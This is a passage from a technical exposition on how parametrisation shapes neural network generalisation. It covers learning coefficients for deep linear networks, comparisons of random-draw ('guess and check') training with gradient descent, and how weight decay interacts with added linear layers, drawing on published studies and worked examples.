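| Network for 5 × 5 matrices | Parameters | λ for a rank-one target |
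|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 25 | 12.5 |
| Two layers, width 5 | 50 | 10.5 |
| Two layers, width 7 | 70 | 12 |
| Two layers, width 9 | 90 | 12.5 |
| Three layers, width 5 | 75 | 10 |
| Three layers, width 9 | 171 | 12.5 |
| Four layers, width 5 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Ten layers, width 5 | 250 | 9.5 |

All eight networks have the same function class, but λ neither consistently rises nor consistently falls with the number of parameters. Adding layers of width 5 increases the parameter count but lowers λ. Widening the layers raises λ again, though never above 12.5. The width of a single wide layer in an otherwise narrow network does not enter the formula, so a three-layer network with hidden widths 5 and 100 has λ = 10.5, the same as a two-layer network with hidden width 5.

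Each time we make ε ten times smaller, the chance of landing near the target falls by a factor of about 10^12.5 for the single matrix and 10^10.5 for the two-layer network. The ratio of the two-layer network's chance to the single matrix's therefore grows about a hundredfold each time, ignoring logarithmic factors.

That advantage depends on the target. For the single matrix, λ is 12.5 whatever the target. For two layers of width 5, it is 9.5 for the zero matrix, 10.5 for rank one, 11.5 for rank two, 12 for rank three and 12.5 for ranks four and five. Random weights in the factorised model are therefore biased towards low-rank matrices, even without any data or training.

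For the 100 × 100 target of rank 5 from the completion experiments, λ is 5,000 with a single matrix. With hidden layers of width 100, it falls to 3,872 for two layers, 3,496 for three and 3,308 for four. A two-layer network with a bottleneck of width 5 has λ = 487.5, half the target's 975 degrees of freedom. Extra depth shifts the distribution toward low rank, but much less than restricting the function class does.

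### What the exponent leaves out

The learning coefficient λ describes only the limit of very small ε. At ordinary tolerances, the factors in front of ε^λ can matter more than λ. The product of ten standard normal numbers lies within 0.01 of zero in about two thirds of draws, compared with 0.8 per cent for a single number, although λ is ½ in both cases. Similarly, λ stops falling after four layers in the 5 × 5 example, while random products continue to approach rank one as the network gets deeper.

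The rule of counting conditions also doesn't hold for every parametrisation. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi write that λ can in general be lower than half the codimension, and they call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because their λ equals half the codimension. The model y = a³x can compute the same functions as y = wx, and its slope is exactly zero under one condition, a = 0. But the squared error is below ε whenever |a| is smaller than ε^(1/6), so λ is 1/6 instead of ½. Slopes near zero are therefore far more common when three layers share one weight than when they have independent weights.

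### A bound for matrix completion

Singular learning theory relates λ to prediction error under Bayesian averaging, which weights every parameter setting by how well it fits the data. If the model can represent the target, the expected excess error with n training examples is approximately λ/n. This approximation holds only as n goes to infinity for a fixed model, so it is poorly suited to problems with more parameters than data.

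Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, derived a bound for finite n. They applied it to two-layer matrix completion from n noisy entries, chosen at random with repetition. Their learner draws its weights from the starting distribution after multiplying the density by exp(−ωnR), where R is the average training loss and ω is a positive constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error per entry over these draws is at most

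(c/n) [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C]

Here c depends on ω, the noise and the permitted size of the entries, and C does not depend on n. Wang and Yang emphasise that λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters, especially when the matrix has many more rows than columns. But they motivate the result with hidden layers much narrower than the matrix. Such layers also make the function class smaller, so a low λ does not come from the parametrisation alone.

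The constant C also makes the bound less informative for small samples. For a d₁ × d₂ matrix and hidden width H, C can be of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. In the 5 × 5 example with H = 5, this is 250 before the logarithm. The leading term λ log n is about 97 at n = 10,000 and would reach 250 only at around 20 billion observations. The bound shows how the error depends on λ, but it does not yet explain why completion works well with a few thousand entries.

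Their formula for λ also seems to have a sign error in the case where the two dimensions, the width and the target's rank add up to an odd number. For width 6 in the 5 × 5 example, it gives 11.25, whereas Aoyagi and Watanabe's older formula gives 11.5. Counting conditions supports 11.5, because it gives half a whole number, which 11.25 is not.

Wang and Yang extend earlier work by Nagayasu and Watanabe to give a further bound for ReLU networks. If a small ReLU network can compute the target, λ for a larger one is at most half the number of parameters in the small network, however many units the larger one has. In linear networks, widening the layers can raise λ well above that level. The difference arises because a ReLU unit, unlike a linear unit, can output zero for every input in the data's range and stay at zero when its weights change slightly. Such a unit imposes no conditions on the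 other weights. But the probability that every surplus unit outputs zero in this way falls as their number grows, so a very wide ReLU network with a low λ can have a tiny prefactor.

### From random weights to training

The probabilities also depend on which weights we count. Cohen and colleagues proposed a volume as an explanation of low rank, but it covers only balanced weights. For 2 × 2 matrices and N layers, their formula implies that the volume where the smaller singular value is below s shrinks as s^(1/N). With three layers, making s a thousand times smaller reduces the volume only tenfold. For independent Gaussian weights, the probability shrinks in proportion to s, up to logarithmic factors. Balanced layers share their singular values, so a small value in the product requires only moderately small values in each layer, as in y = a³x.

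Even the exact distribution over starting functions does not determine where training goes from any one of them. If we draw random weights for a two-layer network, then multiply the first layer by 10 and divide the second by 10, each draw still gives the same function, so the distribution over functions and λ are unchanged. But the rescaling changes the balance between the layers, which can be enough to change where training ends, as in the earlier regression example with one hidden unit.

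## Random draws compared with gradient descent

Guess and check is one way to separate the effect of the starting distribution from the effect of training. It draws random weights, tests whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until a draw succeeds, without using gradient descent. If guess and check and gradient descent use the same network, weight distribution and data, a difference in average test error comes from the optimiser.

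Guess and check depends only on the functions that the weights produce, so an imbalance between the layers does not affect it the way it can affect gradient descent.

In a one-layer linear model with Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent and guess and check give exactly the same distribution of solutions. Gradient descent ends at β* + P(β₀), the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the starting vector perpendicular to every training input. Guess and check keeps only the random vectors that fit, and these also equal β* plus a perpendicular part. That part has the same distribution as P(β₀) because, in a Gaussian vector with independent entries of equal variance, it is independent of the part that affects the fit. In the earlier example with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 and standard normal weights, both methods predict 1 on average for the new input (1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.89. If gradient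 descent does better than random draws in a deeper linear network with the same function class, the factorisation must be responsible.

### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained image classifiers without gradients. They used guess and check, and also pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples.

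These results led them to the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise poorly. On this view, SGD generalises mainly because most of the weights it could stop at generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states a stronger version, in which gradient descent reaches a solution with a given test loss about as often as random draws do. The first version could be true even if the stronger one is false, because typical fitting weights might predict far better than chance while gradient descent still finds much better ones.

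### A poor starting scale

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and traced the similarity largely to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. In one test, 2,000 LeNet models (small convolutional image classifiers) were trained with each method on 16 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart. With every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for random draws. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3 per cent and random draws did not improve.

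The large weights produce large scores, so the loss is tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients are then tiny too, so SGD practically stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number multiplies all the class scores equally and leaves the predicted class unchanged.

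Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted all the training images. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is evidence against the stronger version of the hypothesis, but not against the weaker one, because typical fitting networks still classified the digits more accurately than random guessing, which would be right about 50 per cent of the time on two classes.

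### Width and depth in ReLU networks

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that guess and check improves with width. They compared networks at equal loss after dividing the scores by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This product bounds how strongly the output can respond to the input, but the bound becomes looser when the weight matrices have higher rank, so it is unreliable for comparing networks of different widths. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the largest response they measured on the data. At equal loss after this change, guess and check became worse with width. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which does not require rescaling the scores.

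The experiments compared LeNet, fully connected and residual networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. Wider networks generalised better under SGD, but width made little difference to how well random draws generalised or how likely they were to fit the training data. Even the narrowest network had weights that gave high accuracy, since SGD found them when trained on 400 images, but SGD did not find such weights with few images.

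Adding layers consistently made random draws generalise worse, while networks trained with SGD generalised worse or about the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture because it occurs without SGD. They limit this conclusion to small training sets, and suspect that depth would help random draws too if there were enough data to test it.

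These ReLU networks do not share one function class, so what Peleg and Hein call architectural bias combines the effect of which functions are available with the effect of how the weights represent them. Guess and check removes the optimiser from the comparison, but separating these two effects requires a fixed function class.

### Wide linear networks do no better than chance

Alexander and colleagues studied guess and check in matrix sensing, where linear networks provide the fixed function class. They fixed the depth and a tolerance for the training loss, and scaled the weights so that the typical size of the end-to-end matrix stays stable as the hidden layers widen. They proved that, as width grows, the probability that a random draw that fits the training data has low test error approaches the probability for a draw made without using the data. To their knowledge, this was the first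 setting in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

The proof uses the Gaussian limit of wide random products, in which the end-to-end matrix has independent components along perpendicular measurement matrices. The training data are measurements of some of these components, and the test error depends on the others. Keeping only the draws that fit the training data therefore leaves the distribution of the test components unchanged. Because the tolerance is fixed, the probability of fitting approaches a positive number as the width grows, and the conclusion extends to wide but finite networks.

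The earlier 2 × 2 matrix with top row 1, 2 and bottom row 2, ?, whose rank-one completion has 4 as the missing entry, shows how the information disappears. Take a two-layer network with k hidden units and Gaussian weights of variance 1 in the first layer and 1/k in the second. Write a₁ and a₂ for the rows of W₂, and b₁ and b₂ for the columns of W₁. The known entries require

a₁·b₁ = 1, a₁·b₂ = 2 and a₂·b₁ = 2

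and the missing entry is a₂·b₂. For given a₁ and b₁, the data fix only the part of b₂ along a₁ and the part of a₂ along b₁. The rest of each vector stays random with mean zero, so the average missing entry is

4 (a₁·b₁) / (‖a₁‖²‖b₁‖²) = 4 / (‖a₁‖²‖b₁‖²)

With one hidden unit, the denominator is 1 and the missing entry is always 4. In a wide network, ‖a₁‖² is close to 1 and ‖b₁‖² is close to k, so the entry averages about 4/k. With 100 hidden units, its mean across accepted draws is about 0.04 and its standard deviation is about 1. Without conditioning on the data, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 1. Gradient descent in the same network ends near 4 if it starts from small enough weights.

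The network can represent the same matrices in either case, so its function class does not explain the failure. Guess and check depends only on the starting distribution over functions, whereas gradient descent can still benefit from the factorisation.

### Fitting exactly instead of approximately

In the width theorem, the training tolerance stays fixed while the width grows. The result can differ if the width is fixed and the tolerance goes to zero. In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) studied weights drawn at random from those that fit noiseless data exactly. Each new random example reduces the dimension of the set of wrong solutions that still fit, but removes none of the weights that compute the true function. Once the set of wrong solutions has a lower dimension than the set of correct ones, a random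 exact fit is correct with probability one.

In general, this happens by the time there are more examples than independent conditions that the weights must satisfy to give the target. For a rank-one 5 × 5 target and random measurements, singular learning theory gives a threshold of 22 measurements for two layers of width 5, 20 for four such layers, and 26 for a single matrix or two layers of width 9 or more. But 25 independent measurements already determine every entry of the matrix, so random draws gain a little from the narrower factorisations and nothing from the extra parameters of the wide one.

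Yoshida and colleagues apply their theorem to deep linear networks in ordinary regression, with data from a smaller linear network called the teacher. They obtain a threshold of one more example than the teacher has parameters, however large the trained network is. But each example includes the whole output vector, so with d inputs and biases, d + 1 examples in general position determine the function. A teacher always has at least d + 1 parameters, so this happens before the threshold is reached, which makes the threshold's independence from network size less impressive. Their guess-and-check experiments with two, four and six layers agree with the bound, but a low test loss beyond the threshold is not evidence that random weights favour good solutions.

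### Deep linear networks recover rank-one targets

Alexander and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for depth. They fix the width, draw Gaussian weights and rescale them so that the end-to-end matrix has norm 1. If the target has rank one and the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, the probability that a draw that fits the measurements also generalises well tends to one as the number of layers grows.

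Long random products come close to rank one after this rescaling. Suppose a nearly rank-one draw W fits measurements of a rank-one target W*. The difference W − W* then has rank at most two, apart from a small error. The measurements preserve the size of such matrices, and the measurements of W − W* are small because W fits the data, so W − W* must itself be small. W is therefore close to W* even in directions that the training data did not measure.

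The argument must also show that nearly all *fitting* draws are close to rank one, which is harder than showing it for nearly all draws because fitting draws are themselves rare. A random 5 × 5 rank-one matrix of norm 1 lies within 0.1 of a given one about once in 8.5 billion draws. Draws far from rank one must be much rarer than that, or they could make up most of the draws that fit. Using only the 1/L bound given earlier, guaranteeing this would require billions of layers at this accuracy. Typical products approach rank one exponentially fast, so the depth needed is probably far smaller, but the theorem does not specify its constants or identify a useful depth.

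Alexander and colleagues tried to recover rank-one 5 × 5 matrices from 15 measurements. The measurements leave ten of the 25 dimensions of the matrix space undetermined, but a rank-one matrix has only nine degrees of freedom, so a preference for rank one can make recovery possible. As the theorems predict, random draws generalised worse as the layers became wider and better as the network became deeper. Gradient descent generalised well in wide networks where random draws did not.

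### What the two theorems assume

The two theorems use different distributions over weights, because only the depth theorem rescales the end-to-end matrix to norm 1. This difference does not seem to cause the contrast between width and depth. Suppose we apply the same rescaling to a very wide network and a target of norm 1, with 15 perpendicular measurements of equal size. A draw that fits the measurements has the correct total size across the ten unseen components, but their direction is still random. The average squared error on those components is therefore twice that of predicting zero for all of them.

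The theorems also take different limits, one in width and the other in depth. As shown earlier, products of random matrices come close to rank one only when there are far more layers than units per layer. Networks with hundreds of units per layer and a few dozen layers are therefore closer to the width theorem's limit than to the depth theorem's.

The rank-one target matters more, because a nearly rank-one matrix cannot closely fit enough good measurements of a rank-two target. With a rank-two target, guess and check would therefore need increasingly unusual draws as layers are added. These draws might still have low rank, but the theorem does not cover them. Gradient descent from a small initialisation can begin with rank one and add a second direction when the remaining error requires it. The depth theorem therefore shows that a random parametrisation can favour the right answer, but on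 a task where the most extreme preference for low rank happens to be correct.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

Peleg and Hein found that depth hurts random draws, while Alexander and colleagues found that it helps. The linear mechanism in the depth theorem cannot operate in two-class problems like those of Peleg and Hein, because of a symmetry. In a linear classifier with two classes, only the direction of a single coefficient vector β affects the predicted labels. If the first layer has independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, rotating the inputs does not change the distribution of β, so every direction is equally likely. This holds at every depth and width, so guess and check always gives the same distribution of linear classifiers and the same average test accuracy.

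The preference for rank one matters only when the network has several outputs and the data do not determine how they are related. The decline that Peleg and Hein measured must instead involve the nonlinearities, the convolutions or the changed function class. They suggest that deeper random networks produce more complex functions, which would be consistent with the lower probability of matching the labels. Their experiments do not isolate the cause, however.

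Greater depth can also improve random draws from nonlinear networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated the volumes of fitting solutions for a small fully connected network on points arranged in spirals. The solutions' most common test accuracy was very high and increased with depth. Separating spirals requires a complicated boundary, whereas separating a few images of two digits may not. The effect of depth on random draws therefore seems to depend on how well the functions that depth makes common match the task, which would also explain why a rank-one target gives such a favourable result.

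### Larger training sets

Guess and check soon becomes impractical as the number of training images grows. A function that labelled 30 images at random among ten classes would get them all right once in 10³⁰ attempts on average. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) instead moved through weight settings using a random walk that avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often. They estimated how many weight settings produce each accuracy level from how strongly the walk must avoid that level, so they didn't have to wait for successful guesses. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used up to 600 training images.

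The table gives test accuracy for their basic convolutional network. The figures for random draws are the most common accuracies among networks that fit all the training images. For comparison, they trained the same network on the full training set with Adam and a method for binary weights.

| Dataset | Training images | Random draws | Gradient training | Random error divided by gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
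| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. The accuracy gap fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap can narrow even as the trained networks' relative advantage grows. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The error ratio fell only on Fashion-MNIST. The data support the weaker volume hypothesis better than the claim that the optimiser stops mattering.

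Doubling the width of the fully connected hidden layer raised the accuracy of random draws by about 1 to 2.5 points in five of the six cases and barely changed it in the sixth. An extra convolutional layer helped with 30 images on both datasets and hurt with 600. This effect of depth is the reverse of what Peleg and Hein suspected, but the differences are small and the binary weights make the two studies hard to compare.

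*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) gives a result more favourable to random draws. Across several tasks, the most common low-loss networks generally outperformed those that SGD found. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough. This is consistent with the finding that width helps SGD more than it helps random draws.

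Theory also offers some support for random draws in ReLU networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered weights drawn uniformly from those that fit the data, within a fixed range for each weight. If a small network of width w and depth d can approximate the true function closely enough, then with high probability a random fitting network of width W and depth D makes wrong predictions on a fraction of new inputs of order at most

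wdWD/n

for n noiseless examples, leaving out logarithmic factors. A prediction counts as wrong if its error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

The proof places a copy of the small network inside the large one and gives the surplus units strongly negative biases, so that they always output zero. The weights leading out of those units then have no effect and can take any value in the allowed range. The weights in the copy can also vary slightly. With enough training data, these settings together occupy more volume than the settings that fit the data but generalise badly.

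The bound still grows with width and depth. For a small network of width 5 and depth 2 inside one of width 100 and depth 10, wdWD is 10,000, compared with more than 90,000 parameters in the large network. The guarantee therefore needs well over 10,000 examples, and for a fixed number of examples it becomes vacuous as the network widens. Actual random networks may do much better than this upper bound. Madhow and Wang also cover training sets with some corrupted labels, which adds a term proportional to the number of corrupted labels times W/n.

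## Weight decay and extra linear layers in nonlinear networks

The biases described so far arise with no penalty in the loss. Most people train networks with weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Although this penalty is explicit, its effect on the learned function still depends on the parametrisation.

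### What a function costs

The representation cost of a function is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can produce it. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) uses this cost to rewrite weight decay as a penalty on functions. Minimising the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² over the weights θ gives the same function as minimising, over the function class, the loss plus λ/2 times the representation cost.

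Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. For a slope β, that sum is β² in the model y = wx. In y = abx, its smallest value is 2|β|, reached when |a| = |b|. Suppose the loss before weight decay is ½(β − 1)², which is smallest at a slope of 1. With weight decay, the best slope is 1/(1 + λ) for the one-weight model and max(1 − λ, 0) for the two-weight model. At λ = 1, these are 0.5 and 0. Weight decay therefore lets redundant parameters change the final fit even when the data determine the function, which they cannot do without a penalty.

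For an N-layer linear network with end-to-end matrix W, the cost is

N·Σσ^(2/N)

where the sum runs over the singular values σ of W. It is easy to find weights that achieve this. We give every layer the singular values σ^(1/N) and line up the singular directions of adjacent layers. Each layer then contributes Σσ^(2/N) to the sum of squares.

No other choice gives a smaller sum of squared entries across the layers. To prove this, let ‖Wⱼ‖² be the sum of squared entries of layer j. The arithmetic mean of the N numbers ‖Wⱼ‖² is at least their geometric mean, so their sum is at least N times the Nth root of their product. By Hölder's inequality for singular values, this root is at least Σσ^(2/N), so the sum is at least N Σσ^(2/N).

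*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) states the result for hidden layers wide enough to represent every matrix. Extra width does not change the minimum weight-decay penalty for a given matrix.

The table compares a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 to one with singular values 2 and 0.

| Layers | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
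| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.49 |

With one layer, the rank-two matrix has the lower cost. With two layers the costs are equal, and with three or more the rank-one matrix has the lower cost. In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), Jacot expands the cost for very deep networks as N times the rank, plus twice the logarithm of the product of the non-zero singular values, plus terms that vanish as N grows. The cost therefore depends mainly on rank, and matrices of equal rank differ mainly in the logarithmic term.

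These singular values belong to two completions in the earlier example, where both diagonal entries are known to be 1. The identity, where unpenalised training ended, has singular values 1 and 1, and the all-ones matrix has 2 and 0. With three layers and weak weight decay, the all-ones matrix has a lower objective. Training from exactly the same start would still keep the matrix diagonal, but the identity is now a saddle, and adding small, equal off-diagonal entries lowers the objective.

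### Where the penalty and the implicit bias disagree

In an N-layer diagonal network, as in classification, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a coefficient βᵢ is N|βᵢ|^(2/N), so weight decay favours solutions with a small Σ|βᵢ|^(2/N). Without a penalty, gradient flow from equal starting weights that tend to zero favours the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm at every depth of two or more. The two criteria are equivalent for two layers but can favour different solutions for three.

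Take three coefficients and two training examples that require

β₁ − β₂ = 0 and 11β₁ + 11β₂ + 10β₃ = 22

Both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.2) fit the data. Their ℓ₁ norms are 2 and 2.2, so unpenalised gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights ends at (1, 1, 0). In a three-layer network, the smallest sums of squared weights that produce them are 6 and 5.07, so the best solution under weak weight decay is close to (0, 0, 2.2). But training with weight decay may not reach it, because there is also a local minimum close to (1, 1, 0), as in the three-layer classification example.

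The disagreement arises only in problems like regression, where unpenalised weights converge to a finite point. In classification with exponential-type losses, training favours a small ‖θ‖² even without a penalty, so representation cost also describes the implicit bias, although, as noted earlier, training may reach only a stationary point.

Weight decay also changes how much the initialisation matters, because it gradually removes an imbalance between layers that would permanently affect unpenalised training. It adds −λWⱼ to the motion of each layer, so the imbalance Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ, which is otherwise conserved, shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.0005 and a step size of 0.1, it falls by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent. For balanced layers, Arora and colleagues showed that weight decay only adds −λNW to the end-to-end equation.

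Weight decay makes very small starting weights a problem, though. If each of the N layers has size s, the pull of the data on a layer is of order s^(N−1) and the pull of weight decay is λs. With three or more layers, weight decay is stronger close to zero however small λ is, so a network that starts there stays at the zero function. With four layers, λ = 0.0005 and a data gradient of size 1, s must be above about 0.02 for the pull of the data to be stronger. The results for vanishingly small starting weights therefore do not apply to deep networks with a fixed amount of weight decay.

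### Linear layers in front of a ReLU

For a nonlinear comparison, Parkinson and colleagues take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, and replace its first weight matrix with a product:

f(x) = aᵀ[W_{N−1} ⋯ W₁x + b]₊ + c

Here [·]₊ is the ReLU, and N counts the matrices and the output vector a. The linear layers can be as wide as necessary, so every N ≥ 2 gives the same set of functions. Weight decay applies to all parameters except the biases b and c.

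If W is the product of the matrices, the linear formula gives a total cost of

‖a‖² + (N−1)·Σσ^(2/(N−1))

minimised over all the choices of a, W and the biases that produce f. With one matrix in front of the ReLU, the penalty on W is the sum of its squared entries. With two it is twice the nuclear norm, and with more it comes closer to counting the non-zero singular values. A low-rank W means that the hidden units respond only to a few combinations of the inputs.

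Parkinson and colleagues express this as a property of the function. At each input, the gradient of f points in the direction in which f increases fastest. They average the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ over the inputs and call the rank of this average the index rank of f, which is the number of independent directions in which f varies. A function of index rank one, called a single-index model, can be arbitrarily complicated along one direction but is constant in every direction perpendicular to it. They prove that the cost divided by N converges to the index rank as N grows.

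At finite depth there is a trade-off between few directions and smoothness. Let R be the total cost with N = 2, divided by two, which is large for functions that bend sharply. For a function of index rank r, the cost divided by N is at most

r^((N−2)/N) · R^(2/N)

and at least R^(2/N). The two bounds coincide when r = 1, so the formula is then exact.

One of their examples shows how strong the preference can become. They drew 32 training points from the function [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, which has index rank two and R = 2. They also found a function of index rank one that fits all 32 points but oscillates wildly along its single direction, and they estimated its R at 287.5. The true function's cost divided by N is 2 at every depth, which we can check by adding the costs of its two bends, while the oscillating function's cost divided by N is 287.5^(2/N).

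| N | True function | Oscillating function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 287.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 43.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 17 | 2 | 1.95 |

When N is 17 or more, weight decay favours the wrong function over the true one. Parkinson and colleagues trained models with N between 3 and 9 and never saw one with too few directions. The trained models usually had an effective index rank between the true rank and the input dimension. With a little label noise and a well-chosen depth, the effective rank almost always matched the true one, and the extra layers improved predictions. Parkinson and colleagues recommend tuning the number of linear layers.

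Finding the right directions can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For functions with two degrees of smoothness in 20 dimensions, the best achievable squared error shrinks with the number of examples n as n^(−1/6). If the function varies in only two directions, it shrinks as n^(−2/3). But Parkinson and colleagues note that a penalised ReLU network with no extra linear layers already achieves the better rate, according to earlier work by Bach. Extra linear layers might therefore improve only the constant factor in this rate, though that can matter at ordinary sample sizes.

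### Adding nonlinear layers instead

Jacot studies weight decay in networks with a nonlinearity after every hidden layer. The cost divided by depth again converges to a kind of rank, which he conjectures is the bottleneck rank. This is the smallest k for which the network's function can be written as a continuous piecewise linear map from the inputs to k numbers, followed by another such map from those k numbers to the outputs.

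The two kinds of rank can differ. For example, [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ has index rank two but bottleneck rank one. A deep ReLU network can compute this function in its first few layers and then pass on a single number, whereas linear layers placed before the only ReLU must pass on both x₁ and x₂. Jacot's added layers are nonlinear, so at fixed widths they also change the function class.

In one of Jacot's experiments, the training data came from a function of bottleneck rank two. As depth increased, the rank of the weight matrix in the middle of the trained network fell from three to two, then to one. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights shrank to zero, as we expect when weight decay makes zero a local minimum.

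Adding a nonlinear layer can also reduce a function's weight penalty from extremely large to small. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) constructs functions that a penalised ReLU network with two hidden layers can learn from a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many, however wide it is. Adding linear layers leaves much less room for such a reduction. By the bound above, when N is at least 2, a function with a small penalty at N layers has a small R^(2/N), so its R cannot be enormous unless N is large.

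### The MNIST test

In 2018 Arora and colleagues added linear layers to a tutorial network for MNIST digits, which has convolutional layers followed by two dense (fully connected) layers. They inserted a 512 × 512 matrix after the 3136 × 512 dense matrix, and a 10 × 10 matrix after the 512 × 10 one. This added about 15 per cent to the network's 1.6 million parameters without changing the set of functions it can compute.

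The loss on the training batches fell considerably faster. It still fell faster when they tuned the learning rate separately for each network, and when they varied the standard deviation of the starting weights in the factorised layers from 0.001 to 0.5. They did not report test error.

Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann (2020) followed up this work with a much larger set of experiments in *ExpandNets*. In the supplement, they re-ran the MNIST code and found that its weight decay penalised the product of each pair of matrices instead of the two factors separately. Penalising the product puts the same penalty on the function as in the original network, Σσ², while penalising the factors amounts to a penalty of 2Σσ.

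Test error was 0.9 per cent for the original network, 1.1 per cent with the penalty on the product and 0.8 per cent with the penalty on the factors. With the penalty on the product, the total loss fell faster than in the original network, but the training error and the part of the loss that measures fit did not follow the same trend. Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore have come from the penalty term.

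The two factorised versions have the same function class and parametrisation, so comparing them is a rare direct test of where the penalty acts. But the 0.3-point gap corresponds to about 30 of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

### Expanding the convolutions

Guo and colleagues wanted to improve compact image networks, which are hard to train well. They added extra linear layers for training, then multiplied these together afterwards, so the final network had the original size and speed. They expanded dense layers into products of matrices, and convolutional layers in two other ways.

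One was to place a 1 × 1 convolution before and after the original filter. The other was to replace a large filter with a chain of 3 × 3 filters, using three of them for a 7 × 7 filter. In both cases they gave the intermediate layers more channels, usually four times as many. Four times as many is enough for the chain to reproduce every 7 × 7 filter. Four overlapping 5 × 5 blocks cover a 7 × 7 square, and four overlapping 3 × 3 blocks cover a 5 × 5 square, so four channels per input channel and per output channel can hold all the pieces.

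On a small network with 7 × 7 filters, they measured average test accuracy over five runs.

| Expanded layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.63% | 46.63% |
| Dense only | 78.64% | 46.59% |
| Convolutions, with added 1 × 1 filters | 78.47% | 46.90% |
| Convolutions, as chains of 3 × 3 filters | 80.27% | 48.55% |

So the arrangement of the factors mattered more here than depth alone, since a convolution with two extra 1 × 1 layers has the same number of layers as the chain. In a slightly deeper network, expanding only the dense layers reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy in every configuration tested, by up to about two points.

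Longer training does not explain the gains. Expanded networks take more time per pass through the data, so Guo and colleagues also trained two larger compact networks, MobileNet and MobileNetV2, for as long as their expanded versions. On CIFAR-10, MobileNet's accuracy was 89.6 per cent on the normal schedule, 88.9 per cent with the extra time, and 91.8 per cent when expanded.

Their tests with corrupted training data suggest that the expansion affects generalisation as well as training speed. At a corruption rate of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, the small network with 7 × 7 filters had a training error of 74.7 per cent and a test error of 43.3 per cent. Replacing these filters with chains of 3 × 3 filters raised the training error slightly, to 75.7 per cent, but reduced the test error to 33.9 per cent. Better optimisation is unlikely to explain this improvement, because it would have lowered the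 training error. However, these runs used weight decay, so they cannot separate the effect of the penalty on the factors from the implicit bias of gradient descent.

### Testing the low-rank explanation

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, tested whether extra linear layers help because they favour low rank. They began with linear networks of 32 × 32 matrices. In the matrix-completion experiments, changing the depth had also changed the function the network started from. To avoid this, Huh and colleagues gave the shallower networks starting weights with the same low-rank distribution as the product of the matrices in a 32-layer network. Deeper networks still ended at lower effective rank. But the deepest ones did not reach zero training error despite an extensive search over training settings, so not all of these networks fitted the data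 equally well.

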